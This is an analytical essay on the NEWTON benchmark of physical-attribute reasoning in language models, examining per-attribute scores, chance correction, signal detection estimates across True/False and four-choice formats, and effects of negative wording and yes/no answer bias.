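This probably happened because these models gave the same rating to nearly every object. Wang and colleagues describe Flan-T5-Base as strong on elasticity and malleability, and suggest it beat larger Flan-T5 models in this track because some models handle long questions better. But it probably repeated a rating that happened to be common, since it got only 39.9% for elasticity and 32.1% for malleability on the explicit four-choice questions. GPT-4's best result in the first track, 92.5% on brittleness, may have the same explanation.

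If this reading is right, a program that ignored the object and always gave the more common rating for each attribute would beat GPT-4's 57.1%. The explicit four-choice questions are better evidence of what a model knows, because each one contains objects from both ends of the scale, so this strategy would not work on them.

### Easy and hard attributes

The models' four-choice scores vary a great deal by attribute.

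| Attribute | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Flan-T5-XL (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 98.5 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 66.5 |
| Softness | 91.7 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 55.2 |
| Surface hardness | 84.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 57.8 |
| Elasticity | 75.4 | 49.0 | 70.5 | 49.8 |
| Stiffness | 73.8 | 69.1 | 77.9 | 51.6 |
| Malleability | 72.8 | 43.3 | 54.7 | 41.2 |
| Brittleness | 67.8 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
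| Surface smoothness | 64.6 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 32.3 |

On four-choice questions, GPT-4 almost always identified the sharpest or least sharp object, and Flan-T5-Large scored 90.4% on sharpness. Surface smoothness and brittleness had the lowest scores, both for GPT-4 and on average across models. On True/False statements, GPT-4's scores ranged from 60.8% for surface smoothness to 82.3% for sharpness. Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL beat GPT-4 on four-choice questions about elasticity and stiffness, and Alpaca beat it on True/False statements about stiffness, surface smoothness and brittleness.

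Wang and colleagues don't explain why scores differ between attributes. One of several possible explanations is how often people write about each attribute. Recipes, safety notices and crime novels all mention that knives are sharp, but people rarely write that a baseball bat is smooth, so a model that learns from text would have much more information about sharpness.

The wording of the attributes may also affect scores. Annotators judged brittleness by how easily an object breaks on impact, but English speakers usually call a wine glass "fragile" and keep "brittle" for things like old plastic and bones. "Smooth" can describe a surface, a drink or a pudding. A model asked only which object is "most brittle" may therefore apply the word to different objects than the annotators did. Flan-T5-Base scored 14.8% on four-choice brittleness questions, clearly below chance, but 57.1% on sharpness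 in the same format. Unusable replies are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the model may have linked "brittle" with the wrong objects. Replacing the word with "easy to break" would be a simple test.

Errors in the answer key could also lower every model's score on surface smoothness, where annotators agreed on only 79.2% of ratings, compared with 90.5% for sharpness. But disagreement can't be the main cause, because annotators agreed even less on surface hardness (78.9%), and the better models did well there.

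The brittleness questions may also reuse a small set of objects. NEWTON has 2,800 object ratings over eight attributes, an average of 350 each, and brittleness is one of the four attributes that kept fewer ratings than the others. If the 7.5% in the first track is the share of objects at one end of the brittleness scale, that end would have about 25 objects. Every comparison and four-choice question about brittleness has to use at least one of them, so a few strange ratings or ambiguous nouns among them would affect many questions.

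### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on the explicit track for models from 2025 or 2026. The benchmark's project page, *Are Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning* (2023), shows only the original results. Later work has largely moved to testing models on images. *PhysBench* (2025) cites NEWTON but tests models that take images as well as text. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 such models on scenes with moving and colliding objects, but despite its similar name, it is unrelated to NEWTON's explicit questions.

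The closest thing to a rerun is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which adapted NEWTON's implicit questions as one of 46 tasks used to look for neurons that different kinds of reasoning share. Each of its 1,000 items is a pair of questions about the same two objects. For example, one question asks whether a clothes hamper or ice cream should go at the top of a backpack, and the other asks which should go at the bottom. A model gets credit only if it gives the right object the higher probability both times, so guessing would score 25%.

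The researchers ran six open-weight instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. At least three of the six scored above 60% on the NEWTON task, and the average over all nine physical tasks was 81%. These figures are not comparable with the 2023 ones because the questions offer two objects instead of four and do not name the attribute. The researchers also scored answers by probability, so a model could not lose marks for rambling, which was probably Dolly's main problem.

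## Why does one model score differently on True/False and four-choice questions?

GPT-4 scored 69.6% on NEWTON's True/False statements and 78.7% on its four-choice questions. Random guessing would score 50% on the first format and 25% on the second, so the four-choice score is much further above chance.

### Removing the lucky guesses

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the questions and the chance level is g, it gets all the known questions right and a fraction g of the rest. Its accuracy p is then

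$$p = k + (1-k)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

GPT-4's chance-corrected score, k, is (69.6 − 50) / 50 = 39% on True/False statements and (78.7 − 25) / 75 = 72% on four-choice questions.

| Model | True/False, chance-corrected (%) | Four-choice, chance-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39 | 72 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 26 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 49 |
| Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL | 12 | 55 |
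| UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large | 5 | 40 |
| Alpaca-LoRA-7B | 30 | 2 |

The correction widens GPT-4's gap from 9 points to 33, and four other models in the table show a similar gap. Alpaca has the opposite gap, with a True/False score second only to GPT-4's but a four-choice score barely above guessing.

The 50% chance level for True/False assumes that half the statements are true, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many are. The correct answer is "True" for five of the seven True/False questions they print. Seven questions are too few to estimate the share of true statements in the whole set, but if it were about 65%, a model that always answered "True" would match Alpaca's 65.2%.

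The know-or-guess assumption is also crude because a model can have partial knowledge. It may be unsure whether a grater is sharp but fairly confident that a grater is sharper than a pillow. Partial knowledge helps more in some formats than in others, so a fair comparison has to account for it.

### Putting objects on a line

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can also describe partial knowledge. Suppose a model places every object on a line from blunt to sharp. Sharp objects land closer to the sharp end on average, but positions vary, so a few sharp objects land closer to the blunt end than a few blunt ones. The sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average sharp object and the average blunt one, divided by the size of this variation. At d′ = 0, the model cannot tell sharp objects from blunt ones.

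To call a single object sharp, the model also needs a cutoff. In the theory, this cutoff is the criterion, c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which tests when language models choose to act, defines c as the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the two groups, so at c = 0 the cutoff is exactly at the midpoint.

The simplest case is a statement about one object. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a yes/no memory test, and it carries over directly. The model calls a sharp object sharp with probability Φ(d′/2 − c) and a blunt one sharp with probability Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. If half the objects are sharp, accuracy is

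$$P_{\text{single}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}+c\right)\right]$$

which is at its highest, Φ(d′/2), when c = 0.

A comparison of two objects needs no cutoff, because the model only has to see which one lies further along. The difference between the two positions has mean d′ and a scatter of √2, since both objects contribute, so

$$P_{\text{comparison}} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

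In a four-choice question the right object has to lie beyond all three wrong ones. If it lands at x, each wrong object falls short of it with probability Φ(x), and averaging over every possible x gives

$$P_{\text{four}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The integral has no simple solution, but a computer evaluates it easily.

| d′ | Single-object statement (%) | Comparison (%) | Four choices (%) |
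|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 64 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 69 | 76 | 55 |
| 1.8 | 82 | 90 | 78 |

If a model had the same sensitivity in every format, its chance-corrected scores would be fairly close. At d′ = 1.0 they are 38% on single-object statements, 52% on comparisons and 40% on four-choice questions. GPT-4 scores 39% on True/False and 72% on four-choice questions after chance correction, and no single d′ would produce both. Its four-choice accuracy implies a d′ of 1.84, while its True/False accuracy implies about 1.03 if all the statements were about single objects, and less if some were comparisons. A model with a d′ of 1.03 should get about 56% of four-choice questions right, far below GPT-4's 78.7%.

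These estimates assume normal curves with equal spread, a cutoff midway between them, equal numbers of true and false statements, and a usable reply to every question. The result depends more on some of these assumptions than on others.

| Assumption about the True/False set | d′ implied by 69.6% |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.73 |
| Half comparisons, half single-object | 0.85 |
| All single-object | 1.03 |
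| All single-object, cutoff off-centre by 0.5 | 1.16 |
| All single-object, 5% of replies unusable | 1.24 |
| All single-object, cutoff off-centre by 1.0 | 1.63 |

The True/False estimate comes near 1.84 only if the cutoff is badly misplaced. Unusable replies probably matter little for GPT-4. It sometimes answered with a bare "a)", but the scoring program evidently accepted letters, since Flan-T5-XL answered the same way in most of its printed replies and still scored 62.9%. Any habit of favouring one position in the four-choice list would lower accuracy, so correcting for it would widen the gap.

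The gap also appears for each of the eight attributes, assuming that every statement is about a single object and the cutoff is centred. It is smallest for malleability, where the two estimates are 1.1 and 1.6, and largest for sharpness, where they are about 1.9 and 3.6.

### What could lower the True/False score?

One explanation is that True/False questions don't state a cutoff. The answer to "Is a waffle hard?" depends on what the speaker has in mind, since a waffle is fairly hard for a breakfast food but soft for a household object. If the model's cutoff shifts from object to object, the shifts add scatter and lower the apparent sensitivity. To lower d′ from 1.84 to 1.03, though, the cutoff would have to vary about one and a half times as much as the objects do, which is a lot.

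This explanation works only for single-object statements. With a d′ of 1.84, GPT-4 should have got 90% of the comparisons right. If comparisons made up half of the True/False set, it would need to score 49% on the single-object statements, slightly worse than guessing, to average 69.6%. That isn't credible for a model that picks the sharpest object 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the True/False questions are comparisons, but all seven they print are. Unless comparisons were rare, something else lowered GPT-4's score on them.

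The formulas above understate how much elimination helps with four choices. They treat the model as equally unsure about every object, but real knowledge is uneven. Suppose the model knows some objects perfectly and has no idea about the others. A True/False score of 69.6% then means it knows 39% of objects. Given four options, it picks the right one if it knows it. If not, it rules out any wrong ones it knows and guesses among the rest. That strategy scores about 64%, which is better than the scatter model's 56% but 15 points below GPT-4's score.

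Answer bias is another possible explanation. A model that leans towards "True" gets most true statements right and many false ones wrong, but this bias doesn't affect four-choice questions, where "True" is not an option. For bias alone to explain GPT-4's result on single-object statements, GPT-4 would have to be right on about 98% of one kind of statement and only 41% of the other. NEWTON reports results by wording but not by answer key, so this can't be checked from the published tables. Experiments on converted questions have found models with almost exactly that imbalance.

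Bias cannot explain the whole difference in scores, because it moves the cutoff without changing the order of the objects. Laubrock (2026) makes this point in *Represented but misread* about language models that judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. A low d′ on True/False statements may therefore measure how much of the model's knowledge reaches its answer, which can differ between formats.

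### Turning one format into the other

Comparing NEWTON's two scores is awkward because the questions behind them differ. A cleaner experiment takes one question and asks it both ways.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) with True/False questions on seven models in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They took questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a medical exam, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then turned each option into a True/False question. A model that knew the answers should have accepted the right option and rejected the others almost every time.

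The models labeled the right options true but often labeled wrong ones true as well. The table gives the MMLU results for prompts without worked examples, with d′ and c calculated from the two percentages. A negative c means the model answers "true" too readily.

| Model | Right options accepted (%) | Wrong options rejected (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 2.27 | −0.52 |
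| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 1.93 | −0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 1.64 | −0.34 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 1.70 | −1.06 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 1.34 | −0.83 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 1.54 | −0.55 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3 | 52.5 | 0.60 | −0.24 |

In True/False form, LLaMA 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options on questions it had never got wrong in multiple-choice form. On a balanced set of these statements it would score 69.5%, almost the same as GPT-4's score on NEWTON. Its d′ is higher than that of LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-3.5, so it was better at telling right options from wrong ones, but it had a very lenient cutoff for answering True.

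Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models may choose the least incorrect option without regarding the others as false. Two further tests support this. When "None of the above" replaced the right option, LLaMA 3 70B chose it only 22.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%. When asked for every plausible option on questions they had got wrong, models included the right one in 79% to 94% of cases, so it had often been a close second.

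The effect may be smaller than it appears. A model with a firm but baseless preference for one option will pick the right one by luck about a quarter of the time, whatever order the options are in, so some of the "reliable" answers probably did not reflect knowledge. Exam writers also like wrong options that are partly true, and a statement taken out of its list loses the hint that only one answer is best. This is a weaker explanation for a model's errors on NEWTON, whose wrong options come from the opposite end of the scale.

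*AbductionBench* (2026) reports a related effect without using True/False questions. It compares questions that require exactly one choice with questions that allow several. Every model did worse when it could choose several, by 4 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and by 28 points for one with 2 billion. To choose several, a model has to judge each option on its own, not just rank them.

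Models do not always score higher on multiple choice, though. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models 300 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset and 300 short deduction puzzles from the bAbI dataset. Each problem appeared in short-answer, five-option and True/False form. The table gives chance-corrected scores for four of the models, with True/False results averaged over problems whose right answer was "True" and problems whose right answer was "False".

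| Model | Arithmetic: True/False (%) | Arithmetic: five options (%) | Deduction: True/False (%) | Deduction: five options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 87 | 65 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 62 | 9 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60 | 58 | 65 | 49 |
| Gemma 7B | 8 | 43 | 18 | 24 |

On arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B scored below chance in both formats, and three of the other four models did slightly better on True/False than with five options. On deduction, three models did better with five options. The wrong answers probably explain much of this. The false number in an arithmetic statement was a random one with the same number of digits, which is easy to reject. The five-option questions included wrong values within 5% and 20% of the right one, and in a fifth of them the right choice was "Something else". NEWTON's wrong options, by contrast, are as different as possible from the right one. A format's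 difficulty therefore depends heavily on how its wrong answers were chosen, and four-choice questions are not always easier.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues also read the models' working and found that correct True/False answers were poor evidence of sound reasoning. On deduction puzzles where the right answer was "False", GPT-3.5 answered 92.7% correctly but reasoned correctly on only 53.7%. The models tended to answer "True" or "False" first and work through the problem afterwards.

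### Can training close the gap?

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest matched test so far, in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, True/False, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each, and counted a question as solved if the model got at least two paraphrases right. GLM4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the True/False versions and 47.7% of the multiple-choice ones. After correcting for chance, these are about 25% and at least 30%, so the two scores are much closer than in NEWTON. The model solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one of the four forms, but only 12.1% in all four.

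The model was then trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Training on all four formats raised True/False accuracy to 77.5%, which more than doubled the corrected score, from 25% to 55%. The multiple-choice score rose only from about 30% to 37%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised the multiple-choice score by the same amount and left the True/False score nearly unchanged. Because the test questions were new to the model, it probably gained little knowledge about them and seems to have learned how to answer True/False questions. It may also have learned to spot how other language models word false statements, since language models wrote the rewrites. A low True/False score can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

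Newer models have a smaller problem of the same kind. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on questions about Scrum, a method for managing software projects. The models got about 94% of single-answer multiple-choice questions right and about 87.5% of True/False ones. But each format had only 32 questions, so the difference is about two questions, and the two sets were not matched.

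Models that take images also accept false statements. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions about photographs from the Middle East and North Africa into one true and two false statements each. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Standard Arabic, but in 30% of those cases it also accepted at least one of the false ones. Another model, AIN, accepted 97% of the true statements in Arabic dialects, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted at least one false one.

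### Which format is the better measure?

The argument for four-choice questions is that scores depend less on things other than what the model knows about the object. The model does not need to match the annotators' cutoff between true and false, a bias towards answering "True" does not affect the score, and random guessing gets only 25% right. The model's choice of wrong option is also informative. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modelled which wrong options 189 language models picked on 31,554 questions, and predicted the models' other answers better than methods that only record right or wrong.

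A short list of options can help a model answer correctly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave three models the same 100 health questions with and without options, and all three did better with them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that scores fell by 12 to 39 points when models had to compute an answer instead of choosing one. Some models computed a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Scores can also fall when the list gets longer. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), some models that were nearly perfect with a few options lost roughly 70 points with a hundred.

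True/False statements are closer to some real uses. A robot that has picked up an unfamiliar object needs to know whether it will break, and may have nothing to compare it with. A model can rank objects by fragility and still call all of them fragile, which would make a kitchen robot slow and annoying, or none of them, which would be worse because the robot would break things. A True/False test can detect either fault if it reports accuracy separately for true and false statements, but four-choice questions cannot.

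GPT-4's four-choice score is the better evidence of whether it can tell which objects are sharper or softer than others, and its True/False score understates this ability. The True/False score is more relevant to whether the model can be trusted to judge a single object, but it does not quite measure this because NEWTON mixes single-object statements with comparisons. Separating the two would take little work, since Wang and colleagues label every question with its answer and polarity, and the template shows whether it names one object or two. Anyone who reran the track could report, for each template, how often a model accepts true statements and how often it accepts false ones, then calculate d′ and c directly instead of assuming a value for c.

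## Does accuracy change when the question says "not" or "least"?

Anyone who knows that a drill is sharper than a raincoat also knows that a raincoat is less sharp than a drill. A tester can therefore ask about the same fact in both forms, and a model that has learned the fact and interprets the question correctly should be about equally accurate on both. If its accuracy drops on questions with "not", "less" or "least", the model may be relying on the objects and the attribute while giving little weight to the word that reverses the answer.

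### Two faults with the same average

Suppose a model judges 85% of comparisons correctly but ignores negative wording. It reads "less sharp" in "A raincoat is less sharp than a drill" as "more sharp" and answers "False". It therefore gets a negative statement wrong whenever it compares the objects correctly. On a balanced set, it scores 85% on positive statements, 15% on negative ones, and 50% overall, the same as always answering "True" or tossing a coin.

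To tell these apart, a tester needs affirmative and negated statements, with both true and false examples of each. Four of the statements that Wang and colleagues print happen to cover all four combinations.

| | Key: True | Key: False |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | A grater is more sharp than clothing. | A waffle is more hard on the surface than a baseball bat. |
| Negative wording | A raincoat is less sharp than a drill. | Hand towels are less soft than kitchenware. |

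Each fault leaves its own pattern in the cells. The percentages here are for imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Positive, True | Positive, False | Negative, True | Negative, False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 85% and reads the wording | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Knows 85% and ignores negative wording | 85 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| Always answers "True" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

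Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, boil a grid like this down to a few numbers. Write P and N for accuracy on positive and negative wording, with a subscript for the key. Then

$$\text{answer bias} = \frac{P_T + N_T}{2} - \frac{P_F + N_F}{2}$$

$$\text{polarity sensitivity} = \frac{P_T + P_F}{2} - \frac{N_T + N_F}{2}$$

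The model that ignores negative wording has an answer bias of 0 and a polarity sensitivity of 70 points. The model that always answers "True" has a bias of 100 points and a sensitivity of 0. A third measure, the competence floor, is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "True" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "False". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and 50% for both random guessing and the model that ignores negative wording, so it works best alongside polarity sensitivity.

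### NEWTON's scores by polarity

Wang and colleagues report accuracy separately for positive and negative statements, but not by correct answer. Their breakdown can expose a model that ignores "not", but a model that always answers "True" would score the same on both kinds of statement if equal shares of each are true.

| Model | True/False, positive (%) | True/False, negative (%) | Four-choice, "most" (%) | Four-choice, "least" (%) |
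|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.6 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 63.6 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL | 58.8 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large | 53.2 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 40.8 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 53.1 |
| Alpaca-LoRA-7B | 72.0 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 34.7 | 34.3 | 49.3 | 22.3 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.1 | 52.3 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
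| Dolly-V2-7B | 3.3 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

On these averages, GPT-4's accuracy seems to depend very little on wording, and a significance test in the paper found no polarity bias for it. The test found none for Dolly either, but only because Dolly failed nearly every question in both polarities. GPT-4's scores for single attributes are much less even.

| Attribute | True/False, positive (%) | True/False, negative (%) | Four-choice, "most" (%) | Four-choice, "least" (%) |
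|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 70.1 | 53.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Surface hardness | 74.4 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 80.7 |
| Elasticity | 63.0 | 70.1 | 67.5 | 83.4 |
| Malleability | 70.2 | 72.7 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| Brittleness | 64.5 | 69.0 | 75.1 | 60.4 |
| Surface smoothness | 61.6 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 69.8 |
| Softness | 74.8 | 81.1 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Sharpness | 81.4 | 83.2 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

Accuracy differs between positive and negative wording by an average of 7 points on True/False statements and 8 on four-choice questions. Some of these gaps favor positive wording and others favor negative, so they cancel out. GPT-4 was barely better than chance on negative statements about stiffness, but on elasticity it did better with negative wording in both formats.

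This pattern can't come from GPT-4 ignoring "not", because that would lower its negative scores on every attribute it has learned something about. The objects may explain it instead, since "most" and "least" questions use different sets and some sets are probably easier than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 27.7% when asked for the most malleable object and 59.0% when asked for the least malleable.

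A difference in the share of true statements between two sets could also produce a gap, even if the model has no trouble with "not". A model that is right on 90% of true statements and 50% of false ones, whatever the wording, would score 78% on a set where 70% of the statements are true and 62% on a set where 30% are. That 16-point difference is about the size of GPT-4's on stiffness.

Alpaca scored 72.0% on positive True/False statements and 58.5% on negative ones. The gap was widest on sharpness, at 84.2% against 49.5%. A model that had the facts right but ignored the negative wording would have scored about 16% on the negative sharpness statements. Alpaca's four-choice score on sharpness was only 31.2%, which suggests that it didn't have the facts right. The gap probably comes from a lean towards "True", which would fit both results if a larger share of the positive statements were true.

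The printed replies show how strongly a model can lean toward one answer. Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL answered "True" to all seven True/False examples, and Flan-T5-XL answered "False" to six of them. Each got two of the four statements in the crossed table right, while GPT-4 got all four. The seven hand-picked examples surely exaggerate these leans, since Flan-T5-XL scored 62.9% on the full set. But neither model's scores by polarity show them.

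### Picking the "most" object when asked for the "least"

Flan-T5-Base is the only model in NEWTON that clearly seems to answer the same way whether a question says "most" or "least". It scored 49.3% on "most" questions and 22.3% on "least" questions. On elasticity, it scored 66.2% and 13.6%, and the second score is well below the 25% expected from guessing.

A score that far below chance is what one would expect if the model looks for the most elastic object even when asked for the least elastic. Under the know-or-guess assumption, it is then wrong on every question where it knows the objects, and right on a quarter of the rest. If p is its accuracy on "most" questions, its accuracy on "least" questions should be

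$$(1-k)\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \frac{1-p}{3}$$

where k is the share it knows. For elasticity this gives 11.3%, close to the actual 13.6%. For softness it gives 10.9%, and the actual score was 13.4%. On sharpness, though, Flan-T5-Base scored 87.2% on "most" questions and 27.0% on "least", where the formula predicts 4.3%, so it must have taken account of "least" some of the time.

The pattern differs again for brittleness, where Flan-T5-Base scored below chance in both polarities (12.6% and 17.1%). A model that ignored the wording would do well on one polarity, so these scores fit the earlier suggestion that Flan-T5-Base linked "brittle" with the wrong objects.

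Larger versions of the same model handled "least" better. On elasticity, the gap between the two wordings was 53 points for Flan-T5-Base, 27 for Flan-T5-Large and 21 for Flan-T5-XL.

### The same four objects, asked both ways

PROST avoids some of NEWTON's difficulty with objects, because its mass, height and circumference questions put both wordings to the same four objects. (Its affordance questions need different sets, as in NEWTON.)

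Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between each question and its inverse. Across the 17 models without question-answering training, the average difference was 17.6 points, and GPT-2 XL had the largest, at 30.6. For the concepts where a question and its inverse use the same objects, the average was 15.3 points for mass, 16.4 for height and 10.9 for circumference, so swapping objects can't fully explain the difference.

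A difference of 17.6 points is large for models that averaged only 28.5% overall. The extreme case is the smaller RoBERTa model on the questions about which object is likely to break when it falls from a balcony, where its accuracy was 45.0% and its gap 89.6 points. Since half the questions use each wording, it must have scored 89.8% on one and 0.2% on the other. It evidently separated breakable from unbreakable objects almost perfectly, but chose the same kind of object for both wordings.

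The gap between wordings is informative only when accuracy is well above chance. The smallest T5 model had the lowest average gap, 5.5 points, but it was close to guessing on most concepts. On stacking, it scored exactly 25.0% with no gap, as a model would if it chose options by their position in the list. On breakable objects, one model, the largest UnifiedQA (3 billion parameters), combined high accuracy with a fairly small gap, scoring about 88% on one wording and 75% on the other.

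### Do models lean towards "True" or "False"?

Researchers have found biases toward both "True" and "False". In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) turned 2,290 yes/no questions, each with a supporting passage, into pairs of statements. One statement in each pair gave the right answer and the other the wrong one, so both required the same knowledge. ChatGPT rejected 47% of the true statements but accepted only 22% of the false ones. GPT-4 rejected 26% of the true statements and accepted 18% of the false ones. In one example, the question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT answered "False" both to the statement that the answer is "No" and to the statement that it is "Yes".

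ChatGPT's figures imply a criterion c of about +0.35, meaning that it answers "True" too rarely. In the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues on exam questions, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had a c of −0.34, a bias of almost the same size toward "True". The bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a tester can't measure it on one benchmark and use it to correct the scores on another.

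Lack of knowledge may be part of the cause. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they don't know the answer to a yes/no question. Giving them relevant context or the option "I don't know" generally reduced this tendency, while asking them to reason step by step tended to increase it. If the same holds for physical attributes, models should lean most toward "no" on the attributes they know least about, such as surface smoothness.

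Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several wordings: a neutral choice between two labels such as "Valid" and "Void", "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, every model answered "No" to the plain yes/no question more often than it had chosen the matching label, by 31% to 203%. Braun reports that "No" also became more common on the "disagree" question for four of the five models, and concludes that models favour the word "No" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

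The published counts support only part of this conclusion. On the "disagree" question, "No" means that the clause is valid, but Braun's percentages compare those answers with how often the model had chosen "Void". Adding up the answers to "agree" and "disagree" is simpler. A consistent model answers "Yes" to exactly one of the two, so half its answers across the pair should be "Yes". The share was 49% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 65% for the other four models, so those four leaned towards "Yes".

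Studies from 2026 that tested more models also found no consistent direction. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions in every model it covers, usually weaker in larger and instruction-tuned versions. Hasan and colleagues found strong leans in both directions when they tested 29 models on short inferences with words like "probably" and "might", such as whether someone who must be at a party is probably there.

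| Model | Accuracy when the key is "Yes" (%) | Accuracy when the key is "No" (%) | Polarity sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67 | 87 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 82 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23 | 90 | 32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 94 | 10 | −1 |

Qwen 3 0.6B is close to the imaginary model that always answers "True", which is hard to tell from its overall accuracy of 54.8%. Only nine of the 29 models had a competence floor above 50%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores reflect quick answers. Negation doesn't explain the models' leans toward one answer, because only ten models had a floor above 50% when the researchers recalculated it from the positive questions alone.

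NEWTON's printed prompts always list "True" first, as option A, so a model that favours the word "True" gives the same answers as one that favours the letter A, favours the first option or tends to agree. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these preferences by independently varying the wording, order and labels of moral dilemmas given to ten commercial models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a lean towards "No", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its place in the list. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no lean on ordinary yes/no questions but favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral.

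Huang studied moral dilemmas, which have no correct answers, and found that the biases were largest when a model was nearly undecided and disappeared when it had a firm view. They should therefore matter little for questions a model is sure about, such as those on thumbtacks, and a good deal for less certain ones, such as how smooth Brussels sprouts are. A tester could check this by printing "False" first in half the prompts.

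### Negation in newer models

A model can partly ignore "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", by checking which of two candidate words each model assigned the higher probability. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive sentences and 45% to 58% of the negative ones. A model that ignored negation completely would have scored about 5% on the negative sentences, so their scores were roughly halfway between what ignoring the word and understanding it would produce.

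Adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right word on at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to make that word the more likely one. The researchers traced the shortfall to the later layers of the network, where some components promote words that commonly go with the concept, such as "bird" with "fly", regardless of the negation. Switching off the later layers' attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, raised accuracy on the negative sentences to between 64% and 69%.

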